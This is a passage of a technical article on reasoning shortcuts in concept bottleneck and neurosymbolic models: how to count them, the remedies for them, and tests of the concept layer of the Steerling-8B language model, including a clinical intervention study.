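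The rule is the most obvious influence on the number of shortcuts. If the label in the digit task were the sum itself, two images of the same digit g would have the label 2g. The encoder's output for g, added to itself, would have to equal 2g, so the output would have to be g. This holds for every digit, so the number of shortcuts would fall from 31 to zero.

This argument depends on seeing the same digit twice, so the training data matter as well. Marconato and colleagues describe a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An encoder that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 still gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 to the training set forces the encoder to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 as well forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

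The encoder's architecture can change the count by far more. With a separate encoder for each image, the parity task has 512 solutions instead of 32. A single network that takes both images as input could map each of the eight pairs with an even sum to any of those eight, and likewise for the eight pairs with an odd sum. That gives 8⁸ × 8⁸ solutions, or about 281 trillion. When the encoder is unrestricted, each group of M concept combinations that share a label multiplies the count by M to the power M.

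The training objective is the only other thing that affects which encoder the model learns. If it also required different digits to have different outputs, only the eight encoders in the first row of the table would remain.

Deterministic shortcuts can also be combined into non-deterministic ones. In models that reason with probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, any weighted mixture of perfect solutions is another perfect solution. Two deterministic solutions therefore have infinitely many mixtures, though a particular network may be unable to represent them. For example, a driving model could split its probability for each pedestrian evenly between "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian", and it would always stop. But many encoders predict each concept independently. If such an encoder gave each concept a probability of 0.5, "neither" would have a probability of 0.25, and the model would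 predict "stop" with a probability of only 0.75.

### When the model also learns the rule

An ordinary CBM learns its label predictor instead of using a given rule. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to this case, where both the encoder's map α and the label predictor's map β can be wrong.

They first had to decide what counts as right. With a fixed rule, the names of the concepts come with the rule. If the model learns everything from labels, its units have no names until someone matches them with concepts after training. A unit that outputs 0 for hooked beaks and 1 for all other beaks is then perfectly acceptable, as long as the label predictor interprets it that way. Their definition of intended semantics allows for this:

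α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

P reorders the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept separately, without giving two values the same name. The label predictor has to undo both changes and then apply the true rule. Each learned concept must therefore correspond to exactly one true concept, and the label must be right for every combination of true concepts, including those that did not occur in training.

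A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of α and β that predicts the training labels perfectly but does not have the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate this with the parity task, using a training set that never has an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can encode even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct label for every training example: 0 for two even or two odd digits, and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. But for a 2 followed by a 3, it gives −1, which is not a possible label.

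A joint shortcut can occur even when the concepts are correct. With digits from 0 to 3, the missing combinations are (0, 1), (0, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 3). Even if the encoder reads every digit correctly, the label predictor can give any answer for these four pairs and still fit the training data. So 2⁴ = 16 label predictors fit the data, and 15 of them are wrong. Ordinary CBMs with full concept supervision can have the same problem. If black wings and hooked beaks always occur together in the training photographs, the label predictor can use either one in place of the other, regardless of which one the species depends on.

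### Sixty-four against a hundred thousand

The formula for joint shortcuts has the same form as the earlier one:

(number of pairs α, β with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data) − C,

where C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues report that a small version of the parity task has 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 joint shortcuts with a learned one. The comparison needs some unpacking.

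Suppose again that the digits are 0 to 3, with a shared encoder and all 16 pairs in the training data. The learned label predictor is now a table of 16 entries, one for each pair of predicted digits. The encoder only has to avoid giving an even and an odd digit the same output. If it uses r different outputs, training determines r² entries, and the other entries can each be "odd" or "even".

| Different outputs | Encoders | Label predictors for each | Pairs |
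|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| 3 | 48 | 2⁷ = 128 | 6,144 |
| 2 | 12 | 2¹² = 4,096 | 49,152 |

The 24 pairs in the first row have the intended semantics, because the encoder only renames the digits and the table undoes the renaming. The other 55,296 pairs are joint shortcuts, compared with 31 shortcuts under the fixed rule.

The published figures are about twice as large, apparently because the researchers also counted solutions that report the two digits in reverse order. Twice 32 is 64, which includes the intended map, and their appendix accordingly lists 63 shortcuts. Twice 55,296 is 110,592, which agrees with the appendix's estimate of 1.11 × 10⁵. (The main text gives the range of digits as 0 to 4, but the numbers fit the four digits from 0 to 3.)

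Most of the 100,000 joint shortcuts differ only in table entries that the model never uses. Counting those that differ only in this way as one leaves 60 joint shortcuts, or 120 with the reversed ones. The appendix gives an estimate of 127, give or take 6. Learning the rule therefore roughly doubles the number of distinct shortcuts in this task, rather than multiplying it by more than a thousand. The gap widens with more digits. For the digits 0 to 7, the appendix lists about 262,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million distinct joint shortcuts, or 5 × 10²⁰ joint shortcuts if differences in unused entries count.

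The two totals also use different standards. Seven of the 31 shortcuts under the fixed rule only rename the digits, and the definition for learned rules would accept all seven.

The smaller figures better indicate what a model can learn from its training data, but the unused entries matter once someone intervenes. If the encoder outputs only 0 and 1, training determines 4 of the 16 entries. If a person then corrects a digit to 2, the label predictor uses one of the other 12 entries, and its answer is arbitrary.

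### When no shortcut remains

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics, including models whose encoders spread their probability over several concept values. The theorem requires the two earlier assumptions, that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, and a label predictor that satisfies a condition called extremality.

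Extremality requires the label predictor to be less confident when the encoder splits its probability between concept combinations that lead to different labels. For example, when the label is the sum of two digits, the encoder might give (0, 1) and (0, 2) a probability of 0.5 each. The predictor's highest label probability must then be lower than it would be for at least one of the two combinations alone. DeepProbLog satisfies this, because it would give the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each.

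The proof shows that an encoder cannot fit perfectly if it mixes the intended map with another map, because a perfect fit requires a probability of 1 for every correct label. The other map is not a solution, so it leads to a wrong label for at least one training example. If the encoder follows the other map on some images of that example, those images get the wrong label. If it splits its probability between the two maps on a single image, then by extremality the correct label's probability is below 1.

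Predicting the sum of two digits meets the theorem's main condition even when the model has to learn addition. If the encoder gave two different digits the same output, pairing each with a third digit would produce the same pair of outputs but different sums. The encoder must therefore give every digit its own output, and the sums then determine the whole table that maps pairs of outputs to sums.

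The assumptions exclude many of the CBMs in the leakage debate. When the concept set is incomplete, the concepts do not determine the label. Marconato and colleagues showed that the only optimal solutions may then be mixtures unrelated to any deterministic ones, so a count of deterministic shortcuts can miss them. Soft CBMs can also violate extremality. In the migration example, the label predictor assigned full confidence to migration when the "hooked beak" unit output 0.2, even though 0.2 is a mixture of "present" and "absent". Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that CBMs do not satisfy extremality in general, but they show that several popular designs do.

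A perfect fit is also a strong requirement, since real models make some mistakes. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a result from Wang and colleagues for models with a fixed rule and one encoder shared by k images. If k copies of one digit always give a different label from k copies of any other digit, the concept error shrinks at least as fast as the kth root of the label error as the label error approaches zero. For sums of two digits, a model with a label error of 1% could therefore have a concept error on the order of 10%. Parity does not meet the condition, because any digit added to itself is even. The encoder that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 therefore can have zero label error under parity while its concept error is 100%.

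Developers can also check a fixed rule for shortcuts before training. Takemura and colleagues (2026) treat the encoder's map as the unknown in a logic puzzle and check whether the rules allow only one solution. A simple test is to swap two concept values in a valid map and see whether the map is still valid. In the parity task, swapping 0 and 2 changes no label, so the task has a shortcut. However, a task can pass this test and still have a shortcut. If a model has to predict the result of a round of rock, paper, scissors from images of the two hands, swapping any two gestures produces wrong results. But an encoder that reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock still predicts every result correctly.

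## What prevents reasoning shortcuts, and at what cost?

Bortolotti and colleagues tested how often training ends in a shortcut, which counting the possible shortcuts does not show. They trained models on pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, covering all 100 combinations, without concept labels. In one task, the label was the sum of the two digits, which permits no shortcuts when a shared encoder reads each digit separately. In the other, the label was whether the sum was odd.

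Concepts learned without concept labels have no names, so before scoring them, the researchers measured how strongly each learned value correlated with each true digit. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and renamed the values to match.

For each digit, the F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and the concept score is the average F1 over the ten digits. Concept collapse measures how much the encoder merges different digits. It equals 1 − U/T, where U is the number of values the encoder uses and T is the number of true values.

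Suppose an encoder keeps only parity, so it outputs one value for all even digits and another for all odd digits. The pairing might match the first value to 4. The encoder then labels every 4 correctly, but only a fifth of the digits it labels as 4 are 4s, so the F1 for that digit is 0.33. One odd digit gets the same score and the other eight digits get 0, so the average F1 is 0.07. Collapse is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

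| Model | Rule | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CBM | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Self-explaining network | Learned | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

On parity, Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rule as a table of answers, matched the scores of an encoder that keeps only parity exactly, and the CBM's scores were close. DeepProbLog's concept score was only 0.43, even though it had the correct rule from the start. The researchers also tested the learned rules by giving each label predictor the true digits, renamed to match its own values. All three scored between 0.52 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

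The CBM's success on sums depended on a small added loss that encouraged it to use all ten values. Without this loss, its label score stayed at 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score fell from 1.00 to 0.37. The theorem about tasks without shortcuts still holds, because it requires a perfect fit and extremality, which an ordinary CBM does not guarantee. So a developer who has shown that a task permits no shortcuts still has to check the trained model.

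The problem was also severe in drawings of two to four solid objects, with classes defined by rules such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". All three models tested, including the one that had the correct rules, scored 0.99 on labels but at most 0.25 on concepts.

### Labelling the concepts

In the parity task with digits from 0 to 3, 32 encoders fit every parity label. If the developers also label the images of 0 with their digit, the encoder must output 0 for them, an even value for 2, and odd values for 1 and 3, which leaves 8 encoders. Each further digit they label halves the number, so they have to label all four to leave only one encoder.

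This works because the same encoder processes each image separately. A network that receives both images together can classify a 2 correctly beside a 1 but incorrectly beside a 3. In the worst case, according to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, developers would have to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

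Prototypes need fewer labels than full concept supervision. Developers choose a few labelled images of each concept, and the encoder classifies a new image by its distance in feature space from the average of each concept's images. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose among the digit assignments that fit the task labels equally well. In theory, prototypes can remove as many deterministic shortcuts as full concept supervision, provided that the images of each concept form a separate cluster. Handwritten digits nearly meet this condition, but a concept such as "obstacle on the road" is less likely to, because it covers objects that look very different from one another.

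Training on concept labels can also make a model worse at its final task. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes/no concepts and four possible actions. Concept supervision raised the concept F1 from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered the action F1 from 71.4% to 68.2%. Supervision failed for left turns because the annotators had often marked the necessary concepts as absent, so the model learned to predict that they were absent.

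### Labelling the rule

Developers can also train the label predictor on true concepts and their correct labels, without any images. In the four-digit parity task, this removes the tens of thousands of joint shortcuts that depend on a wrong rule, but leaves the 31 that exist under the correct rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on the biased parity task, in which no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. They tested a CBM on new images of the digit combinations seen in training and on the 25 left out. The table gives F1 scores.

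| Concept labels | Rule labels | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, missing pairs | Rule, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without added supervision, the CBM got nearly every digit pair missing from the training data wrong, as one would expect if it had learned to subtract. Full concept supervision taught it to read the digits, but the training data contained no examples from which the label predictor could learn to handle an even digit followed by an odd one.

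The second row's score of 0.01 is surprising. Under the correct rule, an encoder that fits the familiar pairs must give even and odd digits values of opposite parity. The sum of an even and an odd value is always odd, so the model should also get the missing pairs right. The low score implies that the label predictor did not apply the rule to the encoder's outputs. This may be because the encoder outputs probabilities, and examples with exact digits do not fully determine how the predictor responds to mixtures of digits.

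With both kinds of supervision, the label score on missing pairs rose to 0.97. The rule labels presumably included those pairs, so the model had probably been trained on their answers, though not on their images. But the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs, compared with 0.95 on the familiar ones. The lower score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Accurate labels on new combinations therefore do not prove that the model has learned the right rule. The two scores can differ because the label predictor normally receives the encoder's probabilities, whereas the rule test gives it exact digits.

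### More tasks and more rules

Another way to rule out wrong concepts is to train one encoder on several tasks that use the same concepts, so that it has to satisfy all the rules at once. Suppose the training images contain only two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and the encoder can output any digit from 0 to 9. The table counts the ways the encoder can read these four digits and still fit every label.

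| Labels | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

The sum and product leave four readings in this example, although the 2026 overview states that they leave only the intended one. The extra readings remain because neither the sum nor the product changes if the encoder reads the 4 as a 5 and the 5 as a 4. The comparison removes this ambiguity because it treats the first and second digits differently.

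Training on both sums and products worked well in the 2023 experiments. Three kinds of model learned from three pairs of digits, and their concept F1 was about 0% with sums alone, between 38% and 78% with products alone, and at least 98% with both. However, developers need labels for every task, and it is often unclear which second task would help. For example, pairing the "stop or go" task with "brake or accelerate" would add nothing if pedestrians and red lights had the same effect in both.

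Developers can also add a rule to an existing task. For example, they could add to the car's rules that a red and a green light never appear together. If the training data contain scenes with a pedestrian beside a green light, and the encoder recognises green lights correctly, it can then no longer label the pedestrian in those scenes as a red light. Other tasks have no suitable rule to add. The rule for adding digits is already complete, so any change would make it wrong.

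*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests this approach on a task with only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums determine how the encoder must read 0 and 1, but it can still satisfy them while misreading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The paper then adds 0 + 2 = 2, followed by similar sums for 3 and 4. In principle, 0 + 2 = 2 is enough, because it fixes the reading of 2, and the existing sums then fix 3 and 4. If a model still misreads digits after that sum is added, the cause is its training.

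### Reading each object separately

Using a shared encoder to process one digit at a time reduces the number of solutions to the four-digit parity task from trillions to 32. No other remedy removes as many wrong solutions without extra labels. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained models until they had 30 that predicted labels almost perfectly for each method and task. Among the models that predicted sums, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut when one network processed both digits together, but none had when the digits were processed separately.

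They found the same improvement, from 100% to 0%, for the parity of three bits. The improvement depends on the number of bits. A shared encoder that swaps 0 and 1 flips all three bits, which reverses the parity, so the labels expose the mistake. With two bits, the two flips would cancel out.

Processing digits separately also fails to prevent shortcuts when the training data cover too few combinations. In another task, the researchers trained models on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. Every model processed the digits separately, but without additional measures the concept F1 was below 1%.

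The developers must also be able to divide the picture into objects. Bortolotti and colleagues trained an object detector to do this for the drawings of solids. Street scenes need object outlines, which few datasets contain. The remedy is harder to apply to pictures of birds, because a beak and a wing belong to the same object.

### Losses that keep concepts apart

Reconstruction, entropy and contrastive losses need no extra labels. All three discourage the encoder from merging concepts.

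A reconstruction loss requires a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the image from the concepts. If the encoder outputs the same value for 0 and 2, the decoder cannot determine which digit to draw. In the four-digit parity task, perfect reconstruction would rule out all but the eight encoders that give each digit its own value. Seven of those eight mislabel digits, but reconstruction does not rule them out because a decoder can learn to draw a 0 from the value 2 as easily as from the value 0.

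The decoder also needs information about handwriting, which the model stores in additional units. The guarantee holds only if those units contain no information about the digit's identity. Otherwise, the encoder can merge 0 and 2 in the concept layer and store the difference between them in the handwriting units. Reconstructing a street scene is also far harder than reconstructing a digit, so the method is often impractical for real photographs.

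An entropy loss encourages the model to use all concept values equally often across a group of images. It is easy to add, but an encoder can satisfy it without distinguishing the digits. For example, the encoder could give 0 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each for every even digit, and give 1 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each for every odd digit. It would then use all four values equally and always predict the right parity. The loss also encourages equal use when the values are not equally common, as with bird attributes that appear in one photograph in ten.

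A contrastive loss trains the encoder to give the same concepts to two altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. Developers must choose the alterations carefully, since turning a 6 upside down produces a 9. The method discourages the encoder from merging concepts, but no theorem guarantees that it removes shortcuts, and it does not determine which value stands for which digit.

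Bortolotti and colleagues added these losses to models on the full parity task while gradually labelling more digits. The concept labels improved every measure. The three losses, alone or combined, did not improve the concept or rule scores further, but contrastive learning reduced collapse. Reducing collapse may achieve little, however. The self-explaining network in the first table had a collapse of only 0.01, so it kept the digits almost completely separate, but its concept score was 0.49.

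Combining strategies helped when the training data covered only 16 digit pairs. For DeepProbLog, concept F1 was 0.1% with concept supervision or entropy alone, 88.0% with both, and 96.2% when reconstruction was added. The same combinations worked less well, with a best score of 61.5%, for a model trained with the semantic loss, which penalises rule violations during training but predicts labels with a separate neural layer. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the extra layer gives this model more freedom to compensate for wrong concepts.

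### Symmetries, and the cost of checking for them

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of exchanging concept values that leave every rule satisfied.

In one example with the digits 0 to 3, the readings of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the readings of 1 and 2. No rule connects the two pairs, so the encoder can swap the digits within either pair or exchange one pair for the other. This gives eight possible readings even if every digit must have its own value. In rock, paper, scissors, the rules connect all three gestures, but they still hold if the encoder reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock.

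The kind of symmetry determines how many labels a developer needs. One labelled gesture rules out the rotation. In the example with two pairs, a label for 0 also determines 3, but 1 and 2 could still be swapped, so the developer needs a second label. With r possible values and k shortcuts, identifying the intended reading takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. In this example, r is 4 and k is 7, so the minimum is 2. In the worst case, the developer has to label every output on which the remaining readings disagree.

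A developer can check that a set of rules permits no shortcut by writing the rules as a logic program and using a solver to search for any reading that differs from the intended one. Takemura and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut can be verified quickly, but no known method can always establish quickly that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is at least as hard. Finding the smallest set of labels, from a given list, that removes every shortcut is NP-hard.

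These results describe the worst case, but the solver took about half a second or less on each of eight tasks from rsbench. Bortolotti and others released this test suite for reasoning shortcuts in 2024, and it includes arithmetic with digits, logic puzzles about shapes, and driving scenes. The table shows five of the tasks, with the search capped at 10,000 shortcuts.

| Task | Encoder outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts without merging |
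|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two bits differ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Patterns of simple shapes | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The last column counts only shortcuts that give every output its own value. Preventing merging removes both shortcuts from the task with four sums but has little effect on those in the driving scenes. For the shapes and the driving scenes, the researchers used two to eight artificial examples instead of the full training data, and the full data might rule out some of these shortcuts.

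They also tried to repair each task by adding one concept label at a time. The digit tasks needed one or two labels. The driving task needed 21 and the shape task needed 8, which meant labelling every output. On a second driving task, also with 21 outputs, the procedure had not succeeded after 100 steps. This is puzzling because each step should fix an output that was still free, so 21 steps should be enough.

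The rsbench suite includes a tool, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task permits. It represents each possible encoder as a table of zeros and ones that maps true concepts to predicted concepts, and estimates how many tables satisfy the rules. This is useful for comparing designs before training, while the solver of Takemura and colleagues definitively determines whether any shortcut exists. Both require the developer to specify which true concepts occur in the data and how they determine the labels, which is impossible for a developer who wants the model to discover the rule.

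### Making the model admit the ambiguity

If some shortcuts remain after every practical remedy has been tried, a model can at least assign low confidence to its predictions of the affected concepts, but ordinary models usually don't. For example, a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights may predict a red light with 99% confidence.

The BEARS method (Marconato et al., 2024) trains several encoders instead of one. An added loss term encourages them to use different concepts while still predicting the labels correctly, and an entropy term spreads out their concept predictions. One encoder might classify a pedestrian as a red light, and another might do the reverse. Averaging their predictions then gives high uncertainty for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which the encoders agree. According to a 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, 5 to 10 encoders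 are enough in practice.

Several encoders together can represent uncertainty about concepts that a single encoder often cannot. Suppose the task is to say whether two bits differ, and the images show a 1 and a 0. A shortcut that swaps the bits would read them as 0 and 1 and still give the correct label, so a model that reflects this ambiguity should give each reading a probability of 0.5. A single encoder that predicts the bits independently cannot do this without also giving some probability to "0 and 0", which makes the label uncertain. BEARS averages over complete readings, so it can split the probability between the two readings and still predict with certainty that the bits differ. A later method, NeSyDM, achieves this with one diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step and can base later ones on earlier ones.

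*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes an ideal model as one that gives equal probability to every interpretation the data cannot distinguish. In the four-digit parity task, this model would assign a probability of 25% to every value of each digit. It would be useless for reading digits, but a user would know not to trust its concepts.

Developers can also remove shortcuts with fewer labels by asking people to label the concepts on which the encoders disagree, rather than choosing concepts at random or relying on a single model's confidence.

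BEARS is less informative when the model also has to learn the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues tested a version that trains the first encoder and the rule together, then freezes the rule and trains the other encoders. The ensemble can reveal other concepts that fit the first model's rule, but not uncertainty about the rule itself. On sums, where there was no ambiguity to reveal, its label F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary CBM. Agreement between encoders also doesn't prove that the concepts are correct, because several networks may all learn the same simple shortcut.

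### What it takes to fix a meaning

If swapping two concept values leaves every training loss unchanged, training on those losses cannot determine which value is which. The developer has to add something that the swap would change, such as a labelled image or a task that treats the two values differently. The swap does not change reconstruction or contrastive losses, because they train the model to keep values distinct regardless of their names.

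When the label predictor learns its own rule, even an unlimited number of tasks does not determine what each unit represents. Suppose one unit should represent "hooked beak" and another "black wing". The encoder could instead use the second unit to record whether the two features are both present or both absent. The label predictor can work out from the two units whether the wing is black, so the model could still solve every task about beaks and wings. Two binary units can encode the four combinations of these features in 24 ways without losing information, but only 8 of these keep the two concepts in separate units.

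Concept labels remove this freedom only if the labelled examples include birds on which the concepts differ, such as one with a hooked beak and pale wings. A label predictor that learns its rule also needs the correct label for that combination.

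## Does a concept layer locate concepts in a language model?

Nobody can collect such examples for every concept a language model might need. A bird classifier picks one of 200 species using 112 concepts. A language model writes about any subject by choosing tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Even tens of thousands of concepts leave gaps. After "Mozart was born in", the concepts "classical composers" and "birthplaces" fit Salzburg no better than Bonn, where Beethoven was born. A language model that chose tokens using only its named concepts would write badly, so it needs a second route for other information, as in a hybrid CBM.

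### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far, Steerling-8B, a model with 8.4 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning with those it predicts with the highest confidence.

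For each position, 32 layers of the network compute a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary model would multiply h by a vector W_y for each token y to get that token's score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 "known" concepts, which had names before training. Each concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the vectors weighted by their activations. The second part, û, is calculated the same way from 101,196 "unknown" concepts that the model learns during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever the first two parts leave out.

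The last step is linear, so a token's score is k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y. If "court cases" has an activation of 0.5 and the dot product of its vector and the vector for "judge" is 4, the concept adds exactly 2 to the score for "judge". Anyone can read off this contribution, much like a weight in a linear bird classifier.

However, the remainder always makes the three parts add up to the original hidden state. Unless someone changes one of the parts, the last step receives the same numbers as it would without the concept layer, so nothing has to pass through a bottleneck. When Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder from a smaller model, its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short passage fell from about 36% to 31%, and they kept the remainder.

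### Training the named and unnamed parts

People could not label a trillion tokens, so the developers had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They grouped the 14 million different tags into clusters, removed incoherent clusters, merged near-duplicates and had the language model name the remaining clusters. A smaller model then labelled the whole training set, about 11 billion passages.

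The generated names are fairly good. Eight people rated, from 1 to 5, how well different names fitted the words typical of 34 concepts. The generated names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts. The labels on individual passages are less certain. A language model rated them 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant "moderately present".

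A label also applies to a whole passage, usually about 150 tokens long, and does not mark the words that express the concept. The concept loss therefore combines the activations k_t at the hidden positions in a passage into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − ∏(1 − k_t).

If a unit's activations at two positions are 0.5 and 0.2, its combined activation is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. In a passage about fishing, a "fishing" unit can achieve a low loss by responding at "rod" or at "and", so the loss doesn't ensure that the unit locates the concept. Concept supervision on photographs has the same weakness.

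The unknown concepts are trained to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled known concepts. Another loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed part does not duplicate the named part. Madsen and colleagues argue that removing correlation is enough because the last step is linear. Removing it may keep the two contributions to a token's score separate, but it does not prove that information about fishing is only in the "fishing" unit. In the concept-whitening experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, uncorrelated dimensions still contained information about one another's concepts.

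To limit leakage, the developers at first often replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, as in independent training. They cut the share replaced to half during the main training run and to zero in a shorter second stage. In a small test, cutting it to zero early did not harm the model's language ability, but it made the concept vectors match their names much less well.

### Performance, and how much the names explain

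Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

The comparison does not show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the layer and concluded that it has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation. The largest of these runs used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation, so the effect at Steerling's full size is an extrapolation. In the same runs, all four of the paper's interpretability measures improved as computation increased.

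One of those measures, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The known and unknown concepts' combined share of the absolute contributions averaged 87.6% in the base model and 89.3% after the developers trained the model to follow instructions. But this share doesn't distinguish known concepts from unknown ones. If the remainder contributes 1, the share is 90% whether the known concepts contribute 1 and the unknown ones 8, or the reverse. Using absolute values also hides cancellation. If the known concepts contribute +4, the unknown ones −4 and the remainder +1, the share is 89%, although the remainder alone determines the total.

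Madsen and colleagues report only the combined share, so the figure of nearly 90% does not show how much of the text the known concepts explain. The unknown concepts could well account for the larger share, since they learn to supply everything the known ones leave out, and up to 128 of them can be active at a position, compared with 32 known ones. Finding out what an unknown concept represents is the same problem as interpreting a unit in an ordinary network. Replacing û and ε with typical values, as in Debot and Marra's test for side-channels, would show more clearly how much the known concepts explain.

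There is better evidence about which words a known concept promotes. For a sample of concepts, the researchers listed the tokens whose scores each concept's vector raised most, and a language model rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 for the base model, although no loss in the main training run directly rewarded such a match.

Steerling can also estimate which words in a prompt influenced its output by measuring how the output changes as each word's representation moves from "hidden" to its actual value. Hidden tokens appeared throughout Steerling's training, so this comparison is more natural for it than for most language models. But none of the four interpretability measures checks whether the words identified this way are the ones that express a concept.

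### Steering with a concept's own vector

To make the model write about a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale the concept's learned vector and add it to the hidden state at every position still to be filled, from a chosen layer onward. They tested this on 72 concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and for how well the text read.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
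|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the text read worse. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. As part of the second stage, the developers therefore added concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing words typical of it.

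These results show that the model can respond to a concept's vector. They don't show where the model encodes the concept, because the vector enters the hidden state before it is split into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder, so it can also change the last two. Overwriting a known concept's activation is closer to an intervention in an ordinary CBM.

### A clinical test

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Steerling's mistakes by overwriting activations. They gave the model 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each one needed action. Three doctors had classified 144 of them as hazards, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

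Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and raised a false alarm in 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%), so it barely distinguished the two. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards in the other cases. They then set these concepts to various values while the model wrote its reply. The table covers the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. The model had missed 85 of these and detected 47.

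| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from detected hazards | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Each intervention lost more correct detections than it gained. The best of the five fixed values tried for the hazard concepts was 0, which switches them off. A doctor would expect to switch them on. The hazard concepts did no better than random ones (p = 0.84).

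The results resemble what would happen if the model answered each case again. With a 36% chance of detecting any hazard, a second attempt would catch about 36% of the missed hazards and lose about 64% of the correct detections. Basu and colleagues also attribute the corrections to a general disturbance of the model's writing.

### Representing a hazard and acting on it

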